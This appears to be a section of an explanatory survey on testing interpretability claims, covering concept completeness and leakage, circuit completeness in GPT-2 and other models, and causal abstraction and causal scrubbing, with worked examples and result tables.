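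A score of 0.97 measures only how much information the concepts contain, so it doesn't show that the explanation is nearly complete. The additional network that turns concept scores back into internal values has 500 hidden units, and readers never see its steps. A list with one entry, "the network will call this review positive", would score 1 and explain nothing. Yeh and colleagues themselves note that a list can score highly even if its concepts make no sense to people.

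DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, describes a simpler check that needs no additional network. It involves finding other inputs with the same explanation and counting how many receive the same output. Suppose someone explains the lender's decisions with the concepts "earns more than 3,000" and "has missed no payments". Both are true of Ana and Ben, but the lender approves only Ana, so the concepts are not enough to determine the decision.

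### Separating the errors in a concept explanation

Yeh and colleagues compare predictions with the correct labels, not with the network's outputs. If a network and its reconstruction were each right 90% of the time but made their mistakes on different inputs, the concept completeness score would be 1, even though the two disagreed on 20% of inputs. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) compares outputs directly and separates several errors that a single score combines.

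Their framework splits a network at one layer. An encoder turns the layer's values into concept values, and a decoder approximately reconstructs the original values from them. For example, suppose an input produces the values 3 and 1 at that layer, and the rest of the network doubles the first and adds the second, giving 7. If an analyst's only concept records the first value and the decoder fills in 0 for the second, the reconstructed network outputs 6. The concept then receives an importance score of 6 against a baseline of 0.

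| Error | What it compares | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The layer's values and the decoder's version of them | 1 |
| Fidelity | The network's output and the reconstructed network's output | 7 − 6 = 1 |
| Additivity | The reconstructed network's output and the baseline plus the concept scores | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Attribution | The network's output and the baseline plus the concept scores | 7 − 6 = 1 |

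The additivity error is zero, so the importance scores look perfect, but they add up to the output of the wrong network.

Kůr and colleagues also define a model completeness error, which is the smallest error that any function of the concept values could achieve. If the second internal value is always a third of the first, multiplying the concept value by 7/3 recovers the output exactly, so the model completeness error is zero. The problem is then in the decoder, not the list of concepts.

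With each error averaged over a chosen set of inputs (as a root mean square), Kůr and colleagues prove that

model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

Here L is an upper limit on how much the rest of the network can magnify a change in the layer's values. In the example L is about 2.24, so the guaranteed upper limit on the fidelity error is 2.24, while the actual error is 1. If the decoder and the rest of the network only take weighted sums and add constants, three common ways of scoring concepts agree and the additivity error is zero.

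Kůr and colleagues checked these limits on a version of ResNet with five ways of extracting concepts, and every limit held. The real fidelity error was about a quarter of the limit just before the network's final layer and about a tenth of it at an earlier point. With a nonlinear decoder, the limit on the attribution error was hundreds of times higher than the real error, so it guaranteed very little in practice.

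These guarantees cover only averages over the chosen inputs, so they don't rule out the failures on new data that Friedman and colleagues found. They also don't cover what the concepts mean, as Kůr and colleagues acknowledge. An analyst could call every internal value a concept and get a reconstruction error of zero, but the explanation would be no easier to understand than the network's raw numbers.

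### Concept leakage

Some networks have named concepts built in. A concept bottleneck model first estimates a value for each concept, such as 0.9 for "black wings", and then predicts the label from those values. This design is meant to let a reader trace every prediction back to the concepts, but the values often carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Researchers call this concept leakage.

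*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. During training, the model may learn to store clues about the spread in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who sees 0.93 instead of 0.88 would conclude that the model is slightly more certain about the grade, when the difference might reflect the spread instead. If the doctor corrects the grade, the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

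The usual accuracy figures can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, and both predicted every concept and label correctly. The researchers then replaced the models' estimated concept values with the true ones. The first model did as well as a final stage trained on true values. The second scored 67 percentage points lower than such a stage, because it had been relying on extra information in its estimates. Its training had given a tenth as much weight to getting the concepts right.

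If a model performs worse when given the true concept values, the researchers conclude that leakage has occurred. But a model can pass this test and still leak, so they also measure how much more information a concept's estimated value gives about the label than its true value does. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts alone.

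In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) measured leakage in models that classify photographs of celebrities as male or female from 39 other concepts. They ranked the concepts from least to most related to the label, based on the concepts' true values. They then trained two simple classifiers on the first concept, on the first two, and so on, giving one the true values and the other the model's estimates. Concepts that have little to do with the label shouldn't help much, so any advantage from using the estimates is a sign of leakage.

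The average advantage, as a share of the largest possible, was 41% for a standard concept bottleneck model, with "big lips" and "bald" among the concepts that leaked most. A reader who saw that the model had relied on "big lips" would not know how much of that concept's value concerned lips. The figure was 92% for a variant that learned its concepts from another AI system's labels instead of people's. On photographs of birds, the figures for the same two designs were 10% and 2%, so a design that leaks badly on one task may hardly leak on another.

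One remedy for leakage is to round every concept value to yes or no before the final stage. This removes the room for hidden information, but it can lower accuracy if the list of concepts lacks some that the task needs. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that richer representations, which use several numbers for each concept, tend to make leakage worse.

A low leakage score does not show that a model relies on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one of them, ECBM, scored almost zero because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Its concept values therefore did not have to carry extra information, and its concept list would reveal little about how it predicts the label.

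### Whether some leakage is acceptable

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Lists of concepts are rarely sufficient for real tasks, and a model restricted to an insufficient list will be inaccurate. In one experiment, models had to identify 200 bird species from 22 of the 112 available concepts. A model with almost no leakage was right 47.6% of the time. Another model, which had 500 unnamed internal values in addition to the concepts, was right 73.3% of the time.

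The more accurate model still responded sensibly when people corrected its concepts, because training had penalised wrong labels when the true concepts were supplied. It also predicted the concepts about as well as the other model. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five values with the largest weights for each species.

Critics say that someone who sees only the concepts can't reconstruct such a model's reasoning. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions with an insufficient list. But he confuses a list that is insufficient for the task with one that is incomplete as an account of the model. The less accurate model often names the wrong bird, but its final stage uses only the 22 named values, so a reader can recompute its answer from those values and their weights. For the more accurate model, the reader would also need 500 unnamed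 values. Better predictions may justify using them, provided that the developer tells readers about them. Neither model's concept list shows how the network gets from the pixels to the concepts.

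## Testing whether a circuit includes every part the model uses

Some researchers study a network's internal parts to find out how it computes its outputs. They propose a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections, as the source of one behaviour. This implies that the circuit's parts produce the behaviour and that an explanation of it can ignore the rest of the network. The second claim is harder to test because networks often have several parts that can do the same job. Finding out what each part computes requires separate tests.

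### How researchers find a circuit

Circuit researchers treat a network as a graph whose nodes are internal parts, such as attention heads, and whose edges carry one part's output to another. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP, a block that transforms the values at each token separately. Every part adds its output to a running total that all later parts receive as input, so a head in the first layer can directly influence one in the last.

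Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

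They searched backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. It tests whether a head directly affects a later part, such as the output or another head:

1. Run the model on the sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the chosen head its output from the three-name version and hold all the other heads at their original outputs.
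3. Record the value that the later part takes in that run.
4. Run the original sentence once more with only that recorded value changed, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route that passes through them, so a large drop means the chosen head affects the later part directly.

The search first found three heads, called name movers, that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. The next round looked for heads that influence the name movers, and later rounds repeated this step, working back towards the start of the sentence. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that John appears twice, others use this to reduce the name movers' attention to John, and the name movers then copy the other name. Two heads make the right answer less likely.

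Several programs now automate this kind of search. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into three types. Greedy methods such as ACDC test connections one at a time and discard those whose removal hardly changes the output. Gradient methods such as EAP estimate the effect of every connection at once. Mask methods such as Edge Pruning train a switch for each connection to find a small circuit whose output matches the model's.

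### Why matching the model's performance is not enough

The usual test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see how well the remaining parts perform the task. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over three-name sentences. The circuit's logit difference was then within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. Circuit researchers call this match "faithfulness", although it compares only outputs and doesn't test whether the steps are right.

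Wang and colleagues give a simple example of an incomplete circuit that matches the whole model's performance. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, joined by "or", so the model succeeds if either one works. C₁ on its own performs as well as the whole model, so an explanation that names only C₁ passes the test but leaves out half of the parts the model uses. Searching for the smallest circuit makes this omission more likely.

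GPT-2 small has similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Using path patching, they found that other heads had taken over the copying, and they called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Four of these behave much like the originals, while others attend to both names or mainly to the repeated one. The researchers suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards it for working without them, but they did not test this.

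They also built a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the two heads that oppose the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. Someone who judged by performance alone would therefore have chosen the circuit that left out more of the relevant heads.

### The incompleteness score

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to damage the circuit and the model in the same way and check that they still agree. Let F be performance on the task (here the average logit difference), C the circuit, M the model, and K a set of parts belonging to the circuit. Then

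incompleteness score = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A circuit is complete in this sense if the score is small for every K. The next table shows the scores for the two circuits joined by "or", where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

| Proposed circuit | Parts removed from both | Circuit's performance | Model's performance | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
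| C₁ | C₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C₁ and C₂ | C₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C₁ and C₂ | C₁ and C₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row exposes the omission. With C₁ gone, the proposed circuit has nothing left, but the model still succeeds because C₂ is running.

Even if we ignore differences between positions in the sentence, 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a few. They first removed ten random subsets and then each group of heads in turn, such as all the name movers. The circuit and the model stayed close every time, which suggested that the circuit was complete.

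The third method was a greedy search that built K one head at a time, choosing from ten random candidates at each step to make the score as large as possible. It found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. This figure is separate from the circuit's 87% share of performance. With K removed from both, the circuit and the model differ only in the heads outside the circuit, so those heads must matter in ways the explanation doesn't cover.

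The greedy search found sets that mixed heads from different groups. One set contained two name movers, two heads that recognise repeated patterns, and a head that records which token came before. Wang and colleagues could not interpret these combinations, so the search did not show what the circuit was missing. The smaller circuit did about as badly as the larger one under the greedy search, though random and group removals had already shown that it was incomplete.

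The score also covers only the parts that the researchers chose to study. Wang and colleagues left every MLP running in both the circuit and the model. When they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model now favoured the wrong name. The task depends on these MLPs, but the circuit doesn't describe what they do, so a large part of the computation would remain unexplained even if the incompleteness score were zero for every K.

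### Objections to the score

The number of subsets is the most practical difficulty. A low score on a few dozen removals is weak evidence, as the greedy search showed. Chen and colleagues instead remove the whole circuit from the model and measure how badly the model then performs. If C₁ is the proposed circuit in the "or" example, this single removal shows that C₁ is incomplete, because the model still works without it. But if a model needs both of two parts to succeed, removing either one breaks it, so an incomplete circuit that names only one of them passes.

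Niels and Iván, two participants in a training programme for AI alignment research, raised a different objection in a post on the forum LessWrong. If K is empty, the incompleteness score is the difference in performance between the circuit and the model. A circuit that fails the performance test therefore fails the completeness test too, even if it isn't missing anything.

They give the example of a model in which one node, A, performs the task, while two other nodes, which always output +1 and −1, cancel each other out. A circuit made of A and the +1 node gives wrong answers because nothing cancels the +1. By this score, the circuit is incomplete, but removing the +1 node makes it complete. A circuit's result on a test for missing parts should not improve when someone removes a part. Reporting the score for an empty K separately would help readers see how much of the gap appears only after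 further removals.

Niels and Iván also think it is debatable whether a circuit should have to include backup heads. The answer depends on what the circuit is used for. Backup heads do little until other heads fail, so an explanation of how GPT-2 normally chooses Mary may not need them. But anyone who plans to disable the behaviour by removing heads needs to know about them, because removing the three name movers alone would have almost no effect on it.

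As in other ablation tests, whether a circuit passes can depend on the replacement values. If a part outside the circuit always has the same non-zero output, setting that output to zero can make the circuit fail, while replacing it with the part's output on another sentence changes nothing.

### "And", "or" and "adder" gates

Chen and colleagues use the way inputs combine to explain why search programs miss parts. Suppose two parts, A₁ and A₂, feed a third part, B. In an "and" gate, B is active only if both inputs are. In an "or" gate, one active input is enough. In an "adder" gate, each input contributes separately to B.

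Researchers can test the inputs by patching in either of two directions. Noising starts with the original sentence and replaces one part's value with its value from an altered sentence. Denoising starts with the altered sentence and restores one part's original value. In the table below, an input is 1 if it has its original value and 0 if it has the altered one. The test detects an input if changing it changes B.

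| Gate | Noising: inputs start at 1, one changes to 0 | Denoising: inputs start at 0, one changes to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "And" | B goes from 1 to 0: detected | B stays at 0: missed |
| "Or" | B stays at 1: missed | B goes from 0 to 1: detected |
| "Adder" | B goes from 2 to 1: detected | B goes from 0 to 1: detected |

Most search programs use only noising, so they tend to miss inputs to "or" gates. A gradient method tests each input while the other is still active, so it finds neither. A greedy search finds only one. If it replaces A₁ first, B doesn't change, so the search discards A₁ permanently. Replacing A₂ then switches B off, so the search keeps A₂. If it had started with A₂, it would have kept A₁ instead.

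Chen and colleagues solve this by scoring each connection with both noising and denoising, which recovers all the inputs to all three types of gate without testing every combination of parts. Comparing the two sets of results also shows how the inputs combine. Connections that only noising detects belong to "and" gates, those that only denoising detects belong to "or" gates, and those that both detect belong to "adder" gates. The combined search therefore identifies some of the model's steps as well as its parts.

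They tested the method on GPT-2 small using the name task, a task where the model completes a year so that a war ends after it begins, and a task where it chooses between words such as "themselves" and "herself". They combined noising and denoising in ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, and compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model's performance more than removing one found by noising alone. The difference was largest for EAP, the gradient method, which fits the prediction that EAP misses "or" gates entirely.

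The combined circuits also varied less when the researchers repeated each search with 30 random seeds. For 5,000-connection circuits on the name task, pairs found by noising alone differed in about 127 more places than pairs found by the combination when the search used ACDC, and in about 510 more when it used Edge Pruning. This variation affects how to interpret a circuit, because a part that appears only under some seeds may be one of several interchangeable parts.

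In the name circuit, the inputs to an "or" gate almost always had the same function, as expected of backups, while "and" gates usually joined heads with different functions. Removing one input of an "or" gate had little effect on the output, and removing two inputs of an "adder" gate had a much larger effect than removing one.

However, the combined circuits matched the model's performance no better than the noising circuits did, and Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as largely theoretical. The noising and denoising circuits must also be about the same size, or sorting the gates will put some "adder" connections in the wrong category. The method could also miss a backup that the main part normally suppresses, as Niels and Iván describe. Because the backup is suppressed on the original sentence, restoring its value from that sentence in the altered one would have little effect.

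### Whether circuits reproduce a model's errors

GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test sentences. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model more than 99% of the time but reproduce none of its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured agreement separately for sentences the model gets right and sentences it gets wrong. When the model is wrong, a circuit agrees only if it gives the same wrong answer.

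They tested Wang and colleagues' circuit and three circuits found by automated search, including one found with EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP. The next table gives the results of replacing everything outside each circuit with averages.

| Circuit | Size | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
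| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The automated searches were set up to match the model's full output, including its errors, so the gap does not come from rewarding correct answers. Part of the gap might arise because errors are rare in the name task and a search may include too few of them, but rarity can't explain all of it. Google's Gemma model was wrong on 38.4% of the difficult science questions used to find its circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

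Circuits may also match the model less often on its errors because models tend to make errors on close decisions, which any small change can reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with equally close correct answers. The gap in agreement shrank in several science tests but remained in every version of the name task. Giving errors half the total weight during an ACDC search raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

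Restoring omitted heads worked much better. Starting from Wang and colleagues' circuit, the researchers searched for extra heads, each at a specified position in the sentence, that would help it reproduce the model's errors. They added 63 head-position pairs. On 26,000 new sentences, which included 225 errors, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind never reproduced more than 41.3% of the errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name reproduced only 20.4%, so the extra heads were supplying information about particular sentences.

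Some of the information that the added heads read concerned the object in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues took 137 errors that the larger circuit reproduced but the original did not, and changed what the added heads read at the object's position, as if "gave a bone to" had been "gave a snack to". In 107 cases the circuit switched to the right name. GPT-2's choice of name therefore depends partly on what someone is giving, so the original explanation left out an input variable as well as some of the heads.

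Zhang and colleagues treat error agreement as a necessary but not sufficient test. A circuit could reproduce the model's wrong answer for a different reason than the model's. Their detailed tracing also covers only one circuit on one task.

### Whether the tests favour known mechanisms

Some of the same researchers then examined whether the usual performance test would identify a better circuit if a search found one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ten small models built to perform a known internal computation, and four tasks in ordinary language models for which researchers had published circuits. Geng and colleagues made rivals of equal size to each known or published circuit by replacing anywhere from a single part to 75% of the circuit.

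They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's. They then ran each circuit on 100 new prompts and measured how often it gave the model's answer or, for the year task, a valid year. A pair of circuits counted as misranked if the one with the better score did worse on the new prompts.

When the replacement values came from other prompts, the score misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of rival circuits on the four published tasks, and between 0.7% and 16.3% on the ten constructed models. Most of these mistakes were minor. In the misranked pairs on the published tasks, the circuit with the better score was actually worse by an average of 1 to 4 percentage points.

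With zeros as the replacement, the share of misranked pairs on the year task rose from 4.4% to 53.4%. On one constructed model, also with zeros, the worse circuit ranked higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the true mechanism and a rival, and the wrongly favored circuits did worse by an average of 61 points. But averages were not reliably safer. In comparisons with the published name circuit, they led to misranking in 33.9% of cases, compared with 3.9% for zeros.

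The problem also affected circuits that search programs had found. On the four published tasks, with replacement values from other prompts, the score ranked the worse of two equal-sized circuits higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of cases, depending on the program, so even a better search could end with the worse circuit being chosen.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to ablation, which gives the parts left in the circuit inputs they would not receive in the intact model and disrupts some circuits more than others. In 100 selected cases of persistent misranking, restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed the wrong choice in 96. This supports their explanation for those cases but doesn't show what share of all misrankings it accounts for. Their standard for which circuit is better also tests behaviour under ablation, so a circuit could do well on it without using the model's real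 mechanism.

### Whether circuits are consistent and specific

If a circuit explains how a model does addition, mostly the same parts should matter for different sums, and they should matter more for addition than for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call these properties consistency and specificity. They tested both in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic, science questions and the name task.

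For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's parts by estimated effect and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the parts they kept in at least half of the examples. They did this twice. The parts were whole attention heads and MLPs the first time, and individual neurons inside the MLPs the second. The next table gives the results for EAP-IG.

| Measure | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
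|---|---|---|
| Typical share of one example's circuit that the task's circuit covers | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs are consistent but hardly specific. Neuron circuits are much more specific but much less consistent. A second method of ranking parts gave the same pattern. Learned features, which researchers extract from a network in the hope of finding more meaningful units, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them.

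The coarse circuits are unspecific because they share so many parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks had 17 parts in common, 14 of them MLPs. Removing these parts damages addition and everything else, so the damage reveals little about how the model adds. Li and Subramani accept that the sharing may be real, since a model may use the same general-purpose parts for many tasks. In that case, a circuit can correctly list the parts a task needs without showing what is distinctive about the task. Addition was a partial exception, since removing the parts unique to its circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

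The choice of method also changes which parts appear in the circuit. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts in both divided by the number in either. With heads and MLPs as the parts, the two ranking methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average. Circuits that EAP-IG produced for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average.

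Comparisons between models are just as sensitive to method. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained a transformer to predict the next step in short logical proofs, and compared a standard version with one in which training kept 75% of the weights at zero. The ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped strongly between the two, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random. When they compared groups of connections instead, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance. A report that two models "share a circuit" therefore needs to state what was compared and how ties were handled.

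### How many heads a circuit needs

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, by Andrew Gao and William Gao, shows how much a circuit may have to grow to include every part the model uses. Each prompt gives a language model several labeled sentences, with labels such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and then a new sentence to label. The main model, Qwen3-4B, has 1,152 attention heads. Performance is the log probability of the right label minus the log probability of the wrong one, so a margin of 2 means that the right label is about seven times as likely.

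The first version of the circuit contained 67 heads. To test it, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit at the last position of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the circuit favoured the wrong label and did about as badly as a random set of heads or no heads at all. When the replacements were averages over prompts of the same kind, with the same pair of labels, the test could distinguish the circuit's heads from random ones.

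A search of the remaining heads added 12 more, and the resulting 79 kept about 60% of the margin. When the researchers switched to labels with meanings of their own, such as "animal" and "food", they found another 110 heads that had barely mattered with arbitrary labels, for a total of 189. With meaningful labels, the part of the margin that depends on the examples in the prompt was 2.87 in the intact model. The 189 heads alone came within 0.16 of that value, while a random set of the same size lost all of it. The same procedure produced circuits of 122 and 163 heads in two other models.

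The circuit is so large partly because each head has little effect on its own. No head in Qwen3-4B directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads, and in practice many more contribute. Removing any single head lowers the margin by at most 0.14, so a search for individually essential heads would have found almost nothing.

The researchers consider the 189-head circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. But when the labels were arbitrary symbols, the circuit alone produced a margin 0.89 above the intact model's 0.55, while the 79-head version had fallen only 0.28 short. The larger circuit is therefore the worse match by Wang and colleagues' score with no parts removed. The heads still missing from the later layers mostly lower the model's confidence in the answer. The 189 heads are enough to produce the right label, but they don't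 fully account for how confident the model is in it.

The replacement test also covered only the last position of the prompt. The heads that store information at the earlier labels ran as normal, including any that the circuit doesn't name. The evidence for that earlier stage comes from separate experiments, in which the researchers swapped labels or sentences between matched prompts and traced which internal values carried the change.

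## Testing claims about what each part computes

Researchers can find a circuit that contains every part a model uses and still be wrong about what those parts compute. The circuit's incompleteness score doesn't detect this error, because it depends on which parts the circuit contains and not on what researchers think they do. Researchers test their explanation of the parts by changing values inside the network and checking whether the output responds as it should if the explanation is correct.

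### Swapping internal values between inputs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use the example of a network that adds three whole numbers, a, b and c. Its answers are always right, but they don't reveal how it reaches them. One hypothesis is that it computes (a + b) + c and holds the sum of the first two numbers at some location inside, such as a group of neurons. An interchange intervention tests this in three steps:

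1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and store the value at that location. If the hypothesis is right, the value represents 9.
2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the value at the location with the stored one.
3. Compare the output with the prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12. Without the swap, the output would be 6.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, but one swap isn't enough to confirm it, because the network would also output 12 (1 + 11) if the location held b + c. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, a plain-language account of the method, uses (1, 3, 5) instead of (1, 2, 3), and with those numbers the possibilities happen to give different outputs.

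| What the location holds | Output for (1, 2, 3) after the swap | Output for (1, 3, 5) after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| b + c | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| a + c | 2 + 10 = 12 | 3 + 10 = 13 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 9 |

If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs to swap between. Suppose the network gives the predicted output for every pair and passes the same test for the location that is thought to hold c. Geiger and colleagues then call the procedure (a + b) + c a causal abstraction of the network, because every change to an intermediate value in the procedure has an equivalent change inside the network.

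Importance scores for the two locations might show that both matter, but not that one holds a sum. Researchers also use probes, small models trained to read information from a network's internal values. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses that information, whereas a swap changes the output only if later steps depend on the value.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Large networks rarely give the predicted output for every swap, so researchers report the share of swaps for which they do. For one internal variable and n inputs,

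interchange intervention accuracy = (1/n²) × Σ [ N(b, s) = H(b, s) ]

Here N(b, s) is the network's output on input b after it receives the internal value from a run on input s, and H(b, s) is the output the explanation predicts for that swap. The bracket is 1 if the two are equal and 0 if they differ, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of inputs.

A network can answer every input correctly and still score below 100% on this measure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes one that takes two true-or-false inputs and answers all four combinations correctly. The explanation has two internal variables, and each can be swapped across 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 possible swaps. Six of them produce an output the explanation doesn't predict, so the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%.

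Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contained many words such as "every", "no" and "not". A network based on BERT, an early language model from Google, was right 88% of the time, and an older type of network was right 46% of the time. The researchers tested whether each network followed simplified versions of a logical procedure. In one version, the network first computes how the objects of the two sentences are related and then uses the result. The BERT network partly followed the procedure and the older network did not, so a procedure of this kind probably accounts for some of BERT's success.

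To run the test, a researcher has to guess where a network holds a value, which may be spread over many neurons that also have other functions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) addresses this by rotating the neurons' activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates and then reverses the rotation.

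The result also depends on which swaps researchers test. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which to use. In the addition example, swaps between inputs with the same a + b are worthless, because the explanation predicts no change and a location that has no effect on the output would pass. An accuracy figure means little unless the report states the location, the inputs and how the researchers chose the pairs.

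### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually tests whether the output changes as predicted. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, instead makes every replacement that the explanation implies is harmless in a single run, and checks that performance stays the same.

Suppose a network receives three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D checks whether either test succeeded, while the third number and part C are irrelevant. Under this explanation, when the network runs on (5, 6, 7), part A's value can be replaced with its value from a run on (8, 0, 4), because both first numbers are above 3. Part C's value can be replaced with its value from a run on any input.

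The algorithm begins at the output and works backwards. For each part that matters according to the explanation, it picks a random input that gives the same value there, and then does the same for the parts that feed into it. For the other parts it picks any input. Values from real inputs keep their usual range, but they lose any link to the current input that the explanation doesn't mention. The score is

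share recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

where L is the loss, a measure of error that heavily penalises confident mistakes. L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_scrubbed the loss after the replacements, and L_random the loss of a baseline without the relevant information.

Redwood Research tested the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and no bracket closes before it has opened. The explanation was that two attention heads check that the numbers are equal and that the string starts with an opening bracket, while a third head checks the order. The researchers then added claims about where these heads get their information.

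| Explanation tested | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Roles of the three heads, with details for the first two | 88% |
| Roles of the three heads, with details for the third | 84% |
| Roles of the three heads, with details for all of them | 72% |

The share falls as the explanation becomes more specific, because each extra claim permits more replacements, and each replacement could expose an error. The most detailed version mixed values from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

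Recovering 72% of the loss is a weaker result than it sounds. It corresponds to a loss of 1.22, on a scale from 0.0003 for the intact model to 4.30 for shuffled labels. A model that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced", the true share in the test data, would have a loss of only 0.57 and recover 87% by the same formula. The explanation did capture some of the model's behavior, since the scrubbed model still classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The scrubbed model's loss was high because it remained very confident when it was wrong.

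### Refining an explanation of induction

Language models are good at continuing phrases that appeared earlier in a text, an ability researchers call induction. If a text has mentioned "Mr. Dursley" and now reads "Mrs. Durs", a model will probably predict "ley". *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the standard explanation of induction on a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each.

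According to that explanation, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, so the first "ley" carries a mark for "urs". When the model reaches the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer attends to the token with that mark, "ley", and copies it to the output.

An attention head compares the current token's query, which represents the information to look for, with a key for each earlier token, and copies a value from the tokens that match. The standard explanation implies that the induction heads' queries and values depend only on the tokens themselves, and that their keys depend only on the head that marks the previous token. The researchers scrubbed each of these separately and then all three together. They scored the results on a scale where 100% was the model's normal loss of 0.160 and 0% was its loss of 0.213 when the induction heads were given unrelated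 text.

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves several first-layer heads unrestricted | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats three heads, for queries, as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

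The standard explanation was nearly right about the values but missed about half of what the queries contributed. The separate scores guided the revisions. One revision let queries use three tokens, which allows the model to match longer phrases, such as " Durs" rather than just "urs".

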